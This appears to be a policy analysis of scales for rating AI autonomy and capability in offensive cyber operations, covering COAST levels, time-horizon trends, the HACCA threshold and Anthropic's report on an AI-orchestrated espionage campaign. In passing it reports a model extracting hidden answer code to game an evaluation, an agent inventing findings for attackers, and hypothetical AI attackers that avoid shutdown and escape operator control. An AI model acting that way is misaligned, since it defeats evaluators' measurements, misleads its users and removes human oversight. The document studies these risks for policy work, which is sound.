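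Two further ratings go with the level. Audit levels, from AL0 to AL3, rate how fully someone could reconstruct the system's reasoning afterwards. They apply from CL3 upwards, where the system begins to reason for itself. Data handling levels, from DH0 to DH2, set the boundaries within which a tool may process sensitive information. A contract can then specify "COAST 1.0: CL4, AL2, DH1" instead of just permitting automated tools.

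### What a tool can do and what its user allows

COAST rates a tool's capability level separately from its operational level in a particular job. Vendors state the capability level, while testers record the operational level and clients set a ceiling on it. For example, a bank might hire a tester who owns a CL5 tool but require the tester to run it at CL4, with approval gates switched on.

The ceiling can also change from phase to phase. A client might accept CL5 while the tool collects public information, then require strict human control once it touches live systems or sensitive data. This partly answers the Defense Science Board's objection that no single level describes a whole mission.

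Securify treats the capability level as a fixed property of the tool. This works for a finished product, but gates that users can switch off complicate it. A tool with such gates is CL5-capable by Securify's own definition, whatever the vendor recommends. Anyone can delete a gate from open-source code, so only a tool whose maker keeps control of it can have a capability level of CL4. Nobody independently verifies the ratings in version 1.0, a gap Securify acknowledges.

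An AI model on its own is harder still to rate. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, classified 274 papers and concluded that the offensive power of AI hacking agents comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working procedure. The model alone often refuses the same task when someone asks for it directly. Their four-level scale rates the authority that a system is designed to hold:

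- **Level 0:** the system only makes recommendations.
- **Level 1:** it assists a human operator.
- **Level 2:** it carries out parts of the work independently but needs approval at critical points.
- **Level 3:** it runs the whole operation with little or no human intervention.

A Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent may contain the same model. A regulator rating the model would therefore have to estimate the highest level anyone could reach by building software around it, and that estimate could rise after release even if the model stayed the same.

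Ratings of the same tool can differ widely. The survey by Shahriar and colleagues includes PentestGPT among agents that can "already carry out end to end penetration testing", whereas Mayoral-Vilches puts it at Level 2, where a person performs every action. Shahriar and colleagues also found that offensive agents tend to be more autonomous than defensive ones, which more often have to wait for human approval.

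For past incidents, the operational level is usually the one that can be established. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, records the authority an agent exercised in the event rather than the maximum its maker advertised. It rates a Replit coding agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a task a user had delegated. It rates a 2022 posting bot as fully autonomous, even though the bot could do far less than the coding agent, because it chose and published posts with no human check.

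*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a five-level scale for security work. Like Sheridan's older scale, it separates a person approving every action (L2) from a person being able to halt the system (L3), and it treats this distinction as the most important. At L3 the person also sets limits in advance, while at L4 people learn what happened afterwards, if at all. The distinction between L2 and L3 matters in an attack because needing approval for every action holds the AI to human speed, while being able to halt the AI does not slow it down unless someone does so.

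COAST and Mayoral-Vilches disagree on whether an operator's ability to halt an agent should lower its level. COAST puts an agent that needs no approval at the top even if its operator can halt it, because the operator has no required role. Mayoral-Vilches's veto rule keeps the same agent below Level 5. COAST is more useful for anyone worried about misuse, because almost every criminal can switch off their own tools, so hardly any real attack could reach the highest level under the veto rule.

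Scales for defensive work also tend to depend on approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's levels, which cover AI agents in general, require approval before every action at Level 1. The vendor SIRP grades security monitoring centres from L0 to L5 and assigns an "action rate" to each level.

### Labels for attacks

The security company Sophos rates what attackers do with AI, whatever tool they use. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* sorts malicious uses into three categories and calls them "a gradient of autonomy":

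- **AI-generated:** the AI produces something, such as a phishing message, a fake website or a piece of code, and a person uses it.
- **AI-augmented:** the AI strengthens an existing capability while the attack is running, and the person and the AI share responsibility.
- **AI-orchestrated:** the AI carries out the actions, and the person sets the goal.

The middle category does not fit the gradient very well. It includes LameHug, malware that attackers aimed at Ukrainian government targets in 2025. LameHug queried a language model for new commands suited to each machine it infected, so the model was choosing actions with no person present. The category also includes live voice cloning, in which the AI imitates somebody's voice but makes no decisions about the attack. In both cases the AI works during the attack instead of beforehand, so the category reflects timing more than autonomy.

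Sophos's top category, AI-orchestrated, does not require AI to run the whole operation either. It includes attacks in which a person breaks in by hand and an agent takes over from there. Sophos also cites one series of attacks on Mexican government organisations under both AI-generated and AI-orchestrated, since the attackers used AI in both ways. The labels therefore apply to activities within a campaign, and one campaign can have several labels.

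This is less of a problem for Sophos than it would be for a regulator. The company wants a label that defenders can quickly apply to a new incident before a fuller analysis, and the categories call for different responses. Existing defences still work against AI-generated phishing messages, though defenders may face many more of them. Malware that gets its commands from a model during the attack is harder to recognise in advance, and its traffic to an AI service may be one of the few reliable signs. An orchestrated intrusion leaves defenders less time between the first reconnaissance and the damage.

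### Scales for law and hazard policy

Most of these scales are for people who buy, sell or use security tools, or who respond to attacks. They were not designed to decide whether an AI model is hazardous, and this affects what they count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does address that decision. It proposes that every developer adopt the same minimum thresholds, called floors, with several for cyber risk "rather than a single tripwire". The cyber floors rise from assisted operations of several steps, through autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities, to autonomous end-to-end intrusion against hardened targets.

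Only the lowest floor has an exact rule. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing all 32 steps of an attack on a test cyber range is distinguishable from zero. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The limit has to be fixed because success rates keep rising as models get more tokens.

No model released before 2026 had completed the range. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues deliberately made this floor binary. They argue that going from no success to some success is a real shift in capability, and that it would be harder to dispute than a chosen success rate such as 5%.

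They also try to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero before a model reaches the floor. However, the lower end is above zero whenever the model has succeeded at least once, so a single lucky run is still enough. One success in ten, for example, gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. The chance of reaching the floor therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of reaching it in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20.

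The order of the floors is also open to question. The lowest floor is supposed to mark the beginning of assisted operations, but it uses the range, which tests an entire intrusion and which Anterola and colleagues elsewhere describe as their end-to-end measure. The middle floor concerns a component skill, which a model can have without carrying out a larger share of an operation. Anterola and colleagues partly recognise this by proposing to measure discovery and exploitation separately from complete intrusions. In their view, TitanCA, a group of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, passes the discovery floor for that kind of software but not the floor for end-to-end intrusion.

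The proposal by Anterola and colleagues is therefore closer to two ordered triggers, one for skill and one for operations, than to a scale of autonomy. It still improves on a single trigger, because developers could attach different safeguards to each. Anterola and colleagues intend the floors to inform thresholds and audits, and they leave decisions about release to a wider risk assessment.

None of the scales so far ranks systems by who chooses the victim. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, make that choice central. Their problem comes from the laws of war, under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. It is unclear whether a civilian who launches an AI system against a military target and walks away has taken a direct part in what follows. Saito and colleagues argue that the answer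 depends partly on how much of the operation the civilian specified at launch:

1. The target, the method and every step.
2. The target and the type of method.
3. The target only.
4. A class of targets, or an area within which the system selects them.
5. An objective only.

The level describes the person's instructions, so the same AI system can run at any of the five levels. The level doesn't depend on whether the person approves actions during the attack. A user could give an agent only an objective, which is Level 5, and still approve every exploit it proposed. The distinction is useful because people can give up control at two different times, when they write the instructions and while the system is running. COAST's levels mostly describe control during the run.

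The line between Levels 4 and 5 is hard to draw. In one scenario, a volunteer hacker directs an agent at a Russian military logistics provider, and Saito and colleagues rate it Level 5 even though the volunteer has already selected the organisation. Whether the volunteer has chosen the target depends on whether "target" means the company or its individual machines. The researchers suggest that cloud platforms record the level each time somebody launches an agent, but admit that this would miss a volunteer running the software at home. Evaluators could apply the idea more easily by recording how much they tell a model before a test, since a model that breaks into a named server using a suggested method has shown less autonomy than one that starts from an objective.

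### The scales side by side

| Proposal | What it counts | What it rates | Intended user | What the top level means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko | How far tools replace technical expertise | Defensive tools | Security industry and governments | The user states a strategy and the tools carry it out |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Stages handled, then human oversight | Tools | Buyers and practitioners | Every task, in all conditions, with no human veto |
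| Securify | Who decides next and what needs approval | Tools and engagements | Testers, vendors, clients and regulators | No approval needed within a set goal and scope |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Authority the system is designed to hold | Systems in research papers | Researchers and practitioners | A whole operation with little or no human intervention |
| Sophos | The AI's role in the attack | Attack activities | Defenders handling incidents | The AI acts and a person sets the goal |
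| Saito and colleagues | How much the person specifies at launch | The person's instructions | Lawyers and AI governance specialists | The person states only an objective |
| Anterola and colleagues | Skills and completed intrusions | Models | Developers, auditors and regulators | Autonomous intrusion against hardened targets |

Because the top levels mean different things, a single system can be at the top of one scale and well down another. Suppose a gang tells an agent to extort money from dental practices in one country. The agent picks the practices, breaks into their poorly protected networks with the tools it came with, and steals and encrypts their files without asking anyone. It would be CL5 under COAST, AI-orchestrated under Sophos's scale, and at the highest level, 3, under Shahriar and colleagues' scale. It would also be a 3 in Mayoral-Vilches's table, but out of 5, because it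 repairs nothing. Saito and colleagues would rate the gang's instructions Level 4, because the instructions name a class of victims. The agent would not meet Anterola and colleagues' highest floor, because dental practices are not hardened targets.

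## Can task length or attacker strength serve as the scale instead?

An AI agent that robs dental practices without consulting a human reaches the top of COAST, however weak the practices' defences are. Researchers could instead rate a system by the difficulty of its work, measured by how long the work would take a human expert or how strong a group of human attackers would have to be to match it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses both measures. It defines a kind of AI attacker called a HACCA and estimates when one might become feasible.

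### Autonomy and strength together

A HACCA carries out a whole operation against a well-defended network, over weeks or longer, without human supervision. Ee and colleagues measure a system's autonomy by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long an expert would need for them. They measure attacker strength with the operational capacity (OC) levels, five classes of attacker from a RAND Corporation study on protecting AI models from theft. The staff and budget figures are upper limits for a single operation.

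| Level | Typical attacker | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur, over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities, over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | A cybercrime syndicate, such as Conti or REvil, or an insider | 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state, in a standard operation | 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | $1 billion |

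A HACCA must work from end to end without supervision and be at least as strong as an OC3 group, which the researchers picture as ten experienced hackers working for several months.

The researchers give two reasons for choosing OC3. First, attackers at that level move from opportunistic attacks to campaigns. They can sustain an operation for months, combine sophisticated techniques across the whole attack and seriously damage well-defended targets. The researchers cite the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, as an example. Second, an AI attacker at OC3 becomes useful to a government for high-priority espionage, attacks on infrastructure or planting access in a rival's networks before a conflict.

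Ee and colleagues accept that weaker systems could change cyber security too, but they require end-to-end autonomy because a system that runs whole operations could also become an attacker in its own right if its operators lost control of it. A full HACCA therefore needs abilities that have little to do with breaking into systems. It has to set up its own servers, find money and computing power, coordinate its copies, avoid shutdown and improve itself. They count a system that depends on people for its servers or survival as only a partial HACCA. A partial HACCA may still be enough for a criminal who rents the servers and leaves the whole attack to the agent.

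### How researchers estimate a time horizon

The task-length measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

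For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve predicts four successes in five. Neither figure is the time the model itself takes, which may be much shorter.

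A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on METR's software tasks but an 80% horizon of only 55 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.7, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Extending the curve to a task of 192 hours, roughly a month's work, gives a success rate of about 8%. This extrapolates well beyond the tasks METR tested, but it shows why a 50% horizon is not a limit on what an attacker can attempt.

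Because attackers can often retry after a failure, Ee and colleagues recommend also looking at the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. They add that some steps allow only one try. An exploit that crashes a closely watched server may alert the defenders and end the operation, so the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, may be the better guide for those steps.

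### The newest cyber horizons

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the most detailed cyber measurements. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses, for instance by taking apart a compiled program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

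In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without a token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

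Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method with ten professional security experts. It found that the time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). With two million tokens per task, the best models of early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours, or 3.2 hours according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that a larger token budget raised the 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker who can pay for more tokens would be closer to the larger figure.

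Estimates of how fast task horizons are growing agree better than estimates of the horizons. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes a June 2025 study that combined five benchmarks, gave each model one attempt per task and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. AISI's figure for models released up to October 2025 was 1 hour 20 minutes. A few months of progress cannot account for a thirteenfold gap, so most of it must come from the choice of tasks and how researchers ran the tests. A regulator who wrote "one hour" into a rule would also have to name the test.

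Software horizons are longer. On METR's tasks, they doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but have doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

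### Is 2028 to 2030 still a reasonable forecast?

Ee and colleagues treated a 50% horizon of one working month, about 192 hours, as a rough sign that a HACCA was feasible. They used METR's software tasks to represent the work of running the operation, such as setting up servers and secure communications, and AISI's tasks to represent the hacking. By extending each trend, which they called a naive extrapolation, they estimated that AI would reach the one-month horizon in late 2028 on METR's tasks and in spring 2030 on AISI's.

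The last three rows of the table below apply the same arithmetic to newer figures.

| Figures used | Starting 50% horizon | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, original forecast | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, original forecast | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber, AISI's faster trend | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | Mid-2028 |
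| Cyber, Lyptus Research | 3.2 h, early 2026 | 5.7 months | Late 2028 |
| Software, METR's November 2026 update | About 40 h, September 2026 | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 |

The later end of the forecast now looks about a year and a half too late by the researchers' own method. The third row may still be too cautious, because it leaves out the two models that exceeded AISI's trend. Progress in software has also been faster than the original forecast, which implied a horizon of about 16 hours by September 2026, well under half of what METR later measured.

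The forecast dates depend on whether one month is the right target. In an OC3 operation, ten hackers working for three months put in thirty person-months of labour, far more than the one month of work the forecast assumes the AI must do. Many copies of a model could share that work if it can be divided, so the target should reflect the longest piece that a single agent must complete without losing track. Nobody has measured that for a real campaign. Ee and colleagues also considered a six-month target, which moved their window to between 2030 and early 2032. At the doubling times measured since, the longer target would add only about 9 to 15 months.

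They also compiled typical durations from security companies' reports. Intruders move from the first machine to a second after about 48 minutes, try to take control of the network's accounts after 11 hours, get data out after three days and set off ransomware after four. These figures measure elapsed time, whereas time horizons measure work, so the two aren't directly comparable. An intruder may spend most of a week waiting for an administrator to log in. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a median of 14 days in 2025 between a break-in and its discovery, and notes that patient attackers can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. An AI agent could need a lot of patience and very little expert labour, or the reverse.

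### Doubts about the measurements

The tests are running out of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses METR's task-length estimate for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long those take humans. METR has since added longer tasks, but a scale that needs rebuilding each year is awkward to write into a rule.

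Cheating has become another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR has good reason to discount this when testing whether a model can write software. Evaluators have a harder decision in a hacking test, because getting at hidden files is a large part of the skill.

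Benchmarks also overstate how well models handle ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison concerns research, where it is often unclear whether a result is any good. The gap may be smaller in hacking, where feedback is clearer because a stolen password either works or doesn't. But it probably doesn't disappear, since staying hidden takes judgement and the intruder may not learn of a mistake until the defenders respond.

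None of AISI's tasks involves a live defender, and neither test suite covers long-term concealment, coordination between many agents or adapting to an opponent, as Ee and colleagues acknowledge. Abilities can also develop unevenly. In METR's earlier comparisons, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. If a HACCA needs all of these abilities, it won't be possible until the last of them has developed.

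There is little doubt that AI is getting better at offensive cyber operations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December 2026, after two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network.

### METR's eight-hour tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn a time horizon into a threshold. It is a template for companies that have to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the August 2025 version, the cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks autonomously, at a cost similar to or lower than that of hiring human experts. A model reaches this tier if, once evaluators have drawn out its best performance, it solves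 challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted its advanced hacking abilities.

METR offered the tier as an example and invited companies to choose others, including tiers based on uplift. When it revised the template on 18 November 2025, it added that it did not consider the framework state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

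Unlike a test of "significant" uplift, the August tier is easy to check, because evaluators can count how many eight-hour challenges a model solves. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above the 50% mark on AISI's small set of long tasks in the first half of 2026.

It is less clear that the test matches the danger the tier describes. The tier describes a damaging attack that a model carries out alone, which is an operation trigger, but the test uses challenges, and a challenge can consist entirely of reverse-engineering one program. A model could pass on component skills without ever moving from one machine to another. METR also justifies the tier by the prospect of automating attacks that now need skilled teams, while eight hours is one person's working day. For comparison, AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders would take one expert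 about 20 hours.

The cost condition can give a different answer from the eight-hour test. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 for the day's work and a model succeeds once in ten attempts, at $40 an attempt. Each success costs $400 on average, but the model falls far short of 50% reliability. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts would already prefer the model. The cost comparison is the better warning for that kind of attack, which METR's test could miss.

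### What length and strength leave out

Time horizons have advantages over the levels built from stages or decisions. They are continuous, so a developer can see a model approaching a threshold and estimate when the model will reach it. Anyone with the tasks and the human completion times can repeat the measurement. Time horizons also account for difficulty, which COAST leaves out.

A time horizon is a poor measure of autonomy, even though Ee and colleagues use it as one. The evaluator removes all human help before the test begins, so every model works with the same independence, and the test measures how hard a task each can finish. Suppose one model fails an eight-hour task because it needs a single hint, and another fails because it needs directions every ten minutes. Both get the same mark for that task, although a criminal would find the first far more useful.

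A long horizon also doesn't show who makes the decisions in a real attack. A hacker might use a model with a 40-hour horizon only to answer questions. A worm runs without anyone's help, even though it has no horizon worth measuring. The horizon is closer to a measure of capability, and only for the kinds of task in the test.

The OC levels have a different weakness. They describe an attacker's resources, such as staff and salaries, which an AI system does not have. An evaluator therefore has to judge what an OC3 group could achieve and then whether the AI achieves as much. The AI's operators also have their own OC level. Ee and colleagues estimate that if the first HACCAs needed very large models, only OC4 and OC5 organisations could afford to run them, but that OC3 groups could afford HACCAs that used smaller models. They expect costs to fall, so a modest criminal gang might eventually launch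 attacks that once required a state agency. Evaluators would then need to specify whether "OC4" described the gang or the attack.

### A scale with two parts

Strength and autonomy are more useful as separate ratings. An evaluator could use an OC level to rate the difficulty of what a system can do, and an autonomy level, perhaps one of COAST's, to describe who makes the decisions while it runs.

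| | A person approves each action | No approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| **OC1–OC2 strength** | An assistant that helps a beginner attack one website | An agent that breaks into badly protected small firms all night |
| **OC3 strength or above** | A system that finds zero-days for a state's hackers and waits for orders | A HACCA, if it can also sustain itself |

A single number would hide the difference between the weak agent that robs small firms and the strong state system that acts only on orders. The agent could attack thousands of victims at once, whereas people set the pace of the state's system. Defenders would prepare for the agent mainly by fixing basic weaknesses across many firms, and for the state's system mainly by protecting a few important networks.

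Ee and colleagues count only systems in the bottom right-hand corner as HACCAs. A system must meet both conditions, whereas meeting either is enough under OpenAI's definition. The stricter definition suits a report about losing control of AI attackers, since a system that waits for approval is under control in at least that sense. As a general threshold, it would miss the state's supervised system, just as an operation trigger would.

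The left-hand column is also harder to fill in than the right. When an agent works alone, the strength of the attack reflects the strength of the agent. If a hundred state hackers use an AI system, their operation would be OC4 even without it, so the result shows little about what the system added. An evaluator would have to compare the same team with and without the AI, or work out which parts of the attack the AI carried out.

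## How can the share of an operation done without human direction be measured?

The best-known attempt to work out which parts of an attack an AI carried out is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It estimates that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, did 80–90% of the "tactical work" in a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

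### What the 80–90% counts

Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests to its model, Claude. At the peak, the attackers' system made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any team of people could have typed them. Claude also took in far more data than it output as text, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

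The report doesn't define tactical work or publish a tally, and Anthropic is inconsistent about which total the percentage refers to. The report puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", while Anthropic's blog post on the case says AI performed 80–90% "of the campaign". A campaign includes choosing whom to attack, which isn't really tactical work.

The report also gives timings for two examples:

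| Task | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the systems behind it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting the contents of a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the midpoint of each range, people account for only 4–5% of the time, so the share done without human direction would be about 95% if measured by time. It would be even higher if measured by requests, because the AI made thousands of them and people gave only a few approvals. The 80–90% figure therefore looks like a judgement about effort, and it may allow for work outside the two examples, such as building the software that ran the attacks.

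The speed of the requests is weaker evidence of autonomy than Anthropic suggests. It shows that nobody typed each command, but an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. The attackers had built a framework around Claude that kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Where the attackers' rules determined the next step, the work was automated rather than autonomous. Anthropic describes Claude working out which stolen credentials opened which services and which data had intelligence value, so Claude made some real choices, but the request rate can't show how many.

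### What people still decided

People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and made the final decision about which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimates that each campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" such as these. Between those points, Claude mapped networks, found and tested flaws, sorted the stolen data and wrote records that let one operator take over from another. A measure that counted only the critical decision points would put the AI's share at zero.

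Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, points out in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that people had to check these claims, which slowed the campaign. A percentage of all the work therefore overstates the AI's contribution, because it includes work that was useless to the attackers. People also had to do checking that a more reliable model would not have needed.

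PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes security critics as sceptical. Outsiders have little to check the estimate against, because Anthropic's report names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that another security company could compare with its own records. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. Irregular notes that capable attackers can spread their work across several AI providers, so that each one sees a fragment. Anthropic also would not have seen work that the attackers did by hand or with other tools, so the human share could be larger than it thinks.

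The mix of targets may also have affected the figure. Most of the 30 or so attempted intrusions failed, and many probably never reached the later approval points. If Anthropic pooled them all, the figure gives more weight to reconnaissance, which needed the least human involvement.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accepts the figure but is cautious about what it means. It says the attackers moved from being operators to supervisors, notes that the campaign's impact is unknown, and says the AI exploited existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords. That is a fair reading, since the evidence supports the claim that the AI did most of the hands-on work under human supervision but isn't good enough to distinguish 80% from 95%.

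### One operation, four percentages

The choice of unit would matter even with perfect records. Suppose a gang uses an AI agent to steal files from a company, and an investigator later recovers a full log of who did what.

| Stage | Actions by the AI | Hours of labour by the AI | Consequential decisions by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Reconnaissance | 150 of 150 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 1 |
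| Breaking in | 60 of 63 | 30 of 38 | 0 of 2 |
| Moving through the network | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 2 of 2 |
| Sorting the data | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 1 |
| Taking the data out | 22 of 25 | 10 of 16 | 0 of 2 |
| **Whole operation** | **392 of 400 (98%)** | **180 of 200 (90%)** | **4 of 10 (40%)** |

The investigator could also count the stages that involved no human decision. Reconnaissance, moving through the network and sorting the data involved none, so the share is 3 of 6 stages, or 50%.

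Labour here means the time human experts would need for the same work. The AI might finish its 180 hours of labour in 10 hours. If people worked 20 hours alongside it, the AI would account for only a third of the time actually spent.

A decision is consequential if a different choice would have changed who was harmed, whether the gang got in or what it took. In this case the gang chose the company and what to look for, approved the way in and when to use it, and decided which files to take and when to stop. The AI decided which weakness to investigate, which account to use, which machine to try to reach and which data looked valuable. Another investigator might count more or fewer decisions.

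The other units are no more objective. A scan of 1,000 machines could be one action or 1,000, and counting it as 1,000 would raise the AI's share of actions from 98% to 99.4%. The AI's share of stages is even more sensitive to how the investigator divides the operation. If the investigator merged the six stages into three consecutive pairs, each pair would contain a human decision, and the AI's share would fall from 50% to zero.

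The graded scales rely on different units. Sophos's top category depends on the AI carrying out the actions, which suits a count of actions. Time horizons are measured in human labour, and Anthropic's estimate seems to be as well. COAST and the scale by Shahriar and colleagues depend on decisions and approvals, while Saito and colleagues look at the decisions a person makes before launch. Mayoral-Vilches's table counts stages. A developer that restricts models able to run attacks "fully, or mostly" by themselves would find this operation mostly automated if it measured labour, but mostly human if it counted decisions.

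Counting decisions comes closest to measuring how much of an operation was done without human direction, since directing an attack largely means deciding what happens next. Measuring labour gives a better indication of how many attacks a group can run with the people it has. Reporting both describes the operation much better than reporting either alone, but an investigator who can report only one number should at least name the unit.

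Counting the different techniques an attacker used is less helpful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The espionage group had used 30 techniques. The median account had used 16, and several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more than 30. The group differed from the others in how its AI linked the techniques into an operation, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

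### Bottlenecks

Any of these shares is a weighted average. If a is the fraction of a step that the AI performs and w is the weight of that step, then

share = Σ(w × a) / Σw

Counting actions gives each one equal weight, while counting labour weights each step by the hours it takes. Neither method measures how much the attackers need a person at a given step. IAPS points out that some stages of an attack are bigger bottlenecks than others and limit the pace of the whole campaign.

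In the invented operation, people still do 20 of the 200 hours of work, so the same staff could run at most ten times as many operations as before, even if the AI worked instantly. People take only 8 of the 400 actions, and an estimate based on that count would wrongly put the limit at fifty times as many.

The type of human work matters too. Suppose the eight human hours spent breaking in require an expert, and the gang has one expert who works 40 hours a week. The gang can run at most five operations a week. If the AI takes over the other 12 human hours, its share of the labour rises from 90% to 96%, but the limit is still five. If it takes over the expert's eight hours instead, its share rises only to 94%, but the gang no longer needs an expert.

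Averaging test results can hide a bottleneck in the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection). The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51%. The equally weighted average of the three scores rose from about 77% to 84%, although evasion improved by only one point. Against a company with good monitoring, evasion may decide whether the attack succeeds.

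A better weight for each step would be the drop in the attack's chance of success when the human is removed from that step. Evaluators could estimate this in a test by running the same attack repeatedly with and without a person at that step, but they can't do this for a past attack.

### Counting unaided steps on a cyber range

In cyber range tests, no human takes part in any step, so the score measures what the system can do without help. Anthropic's figure instead reflects how one group chose to use the system.

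AISI has published the most complete series of results. One of its test ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that follows a planted chain of weaknesses. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts.

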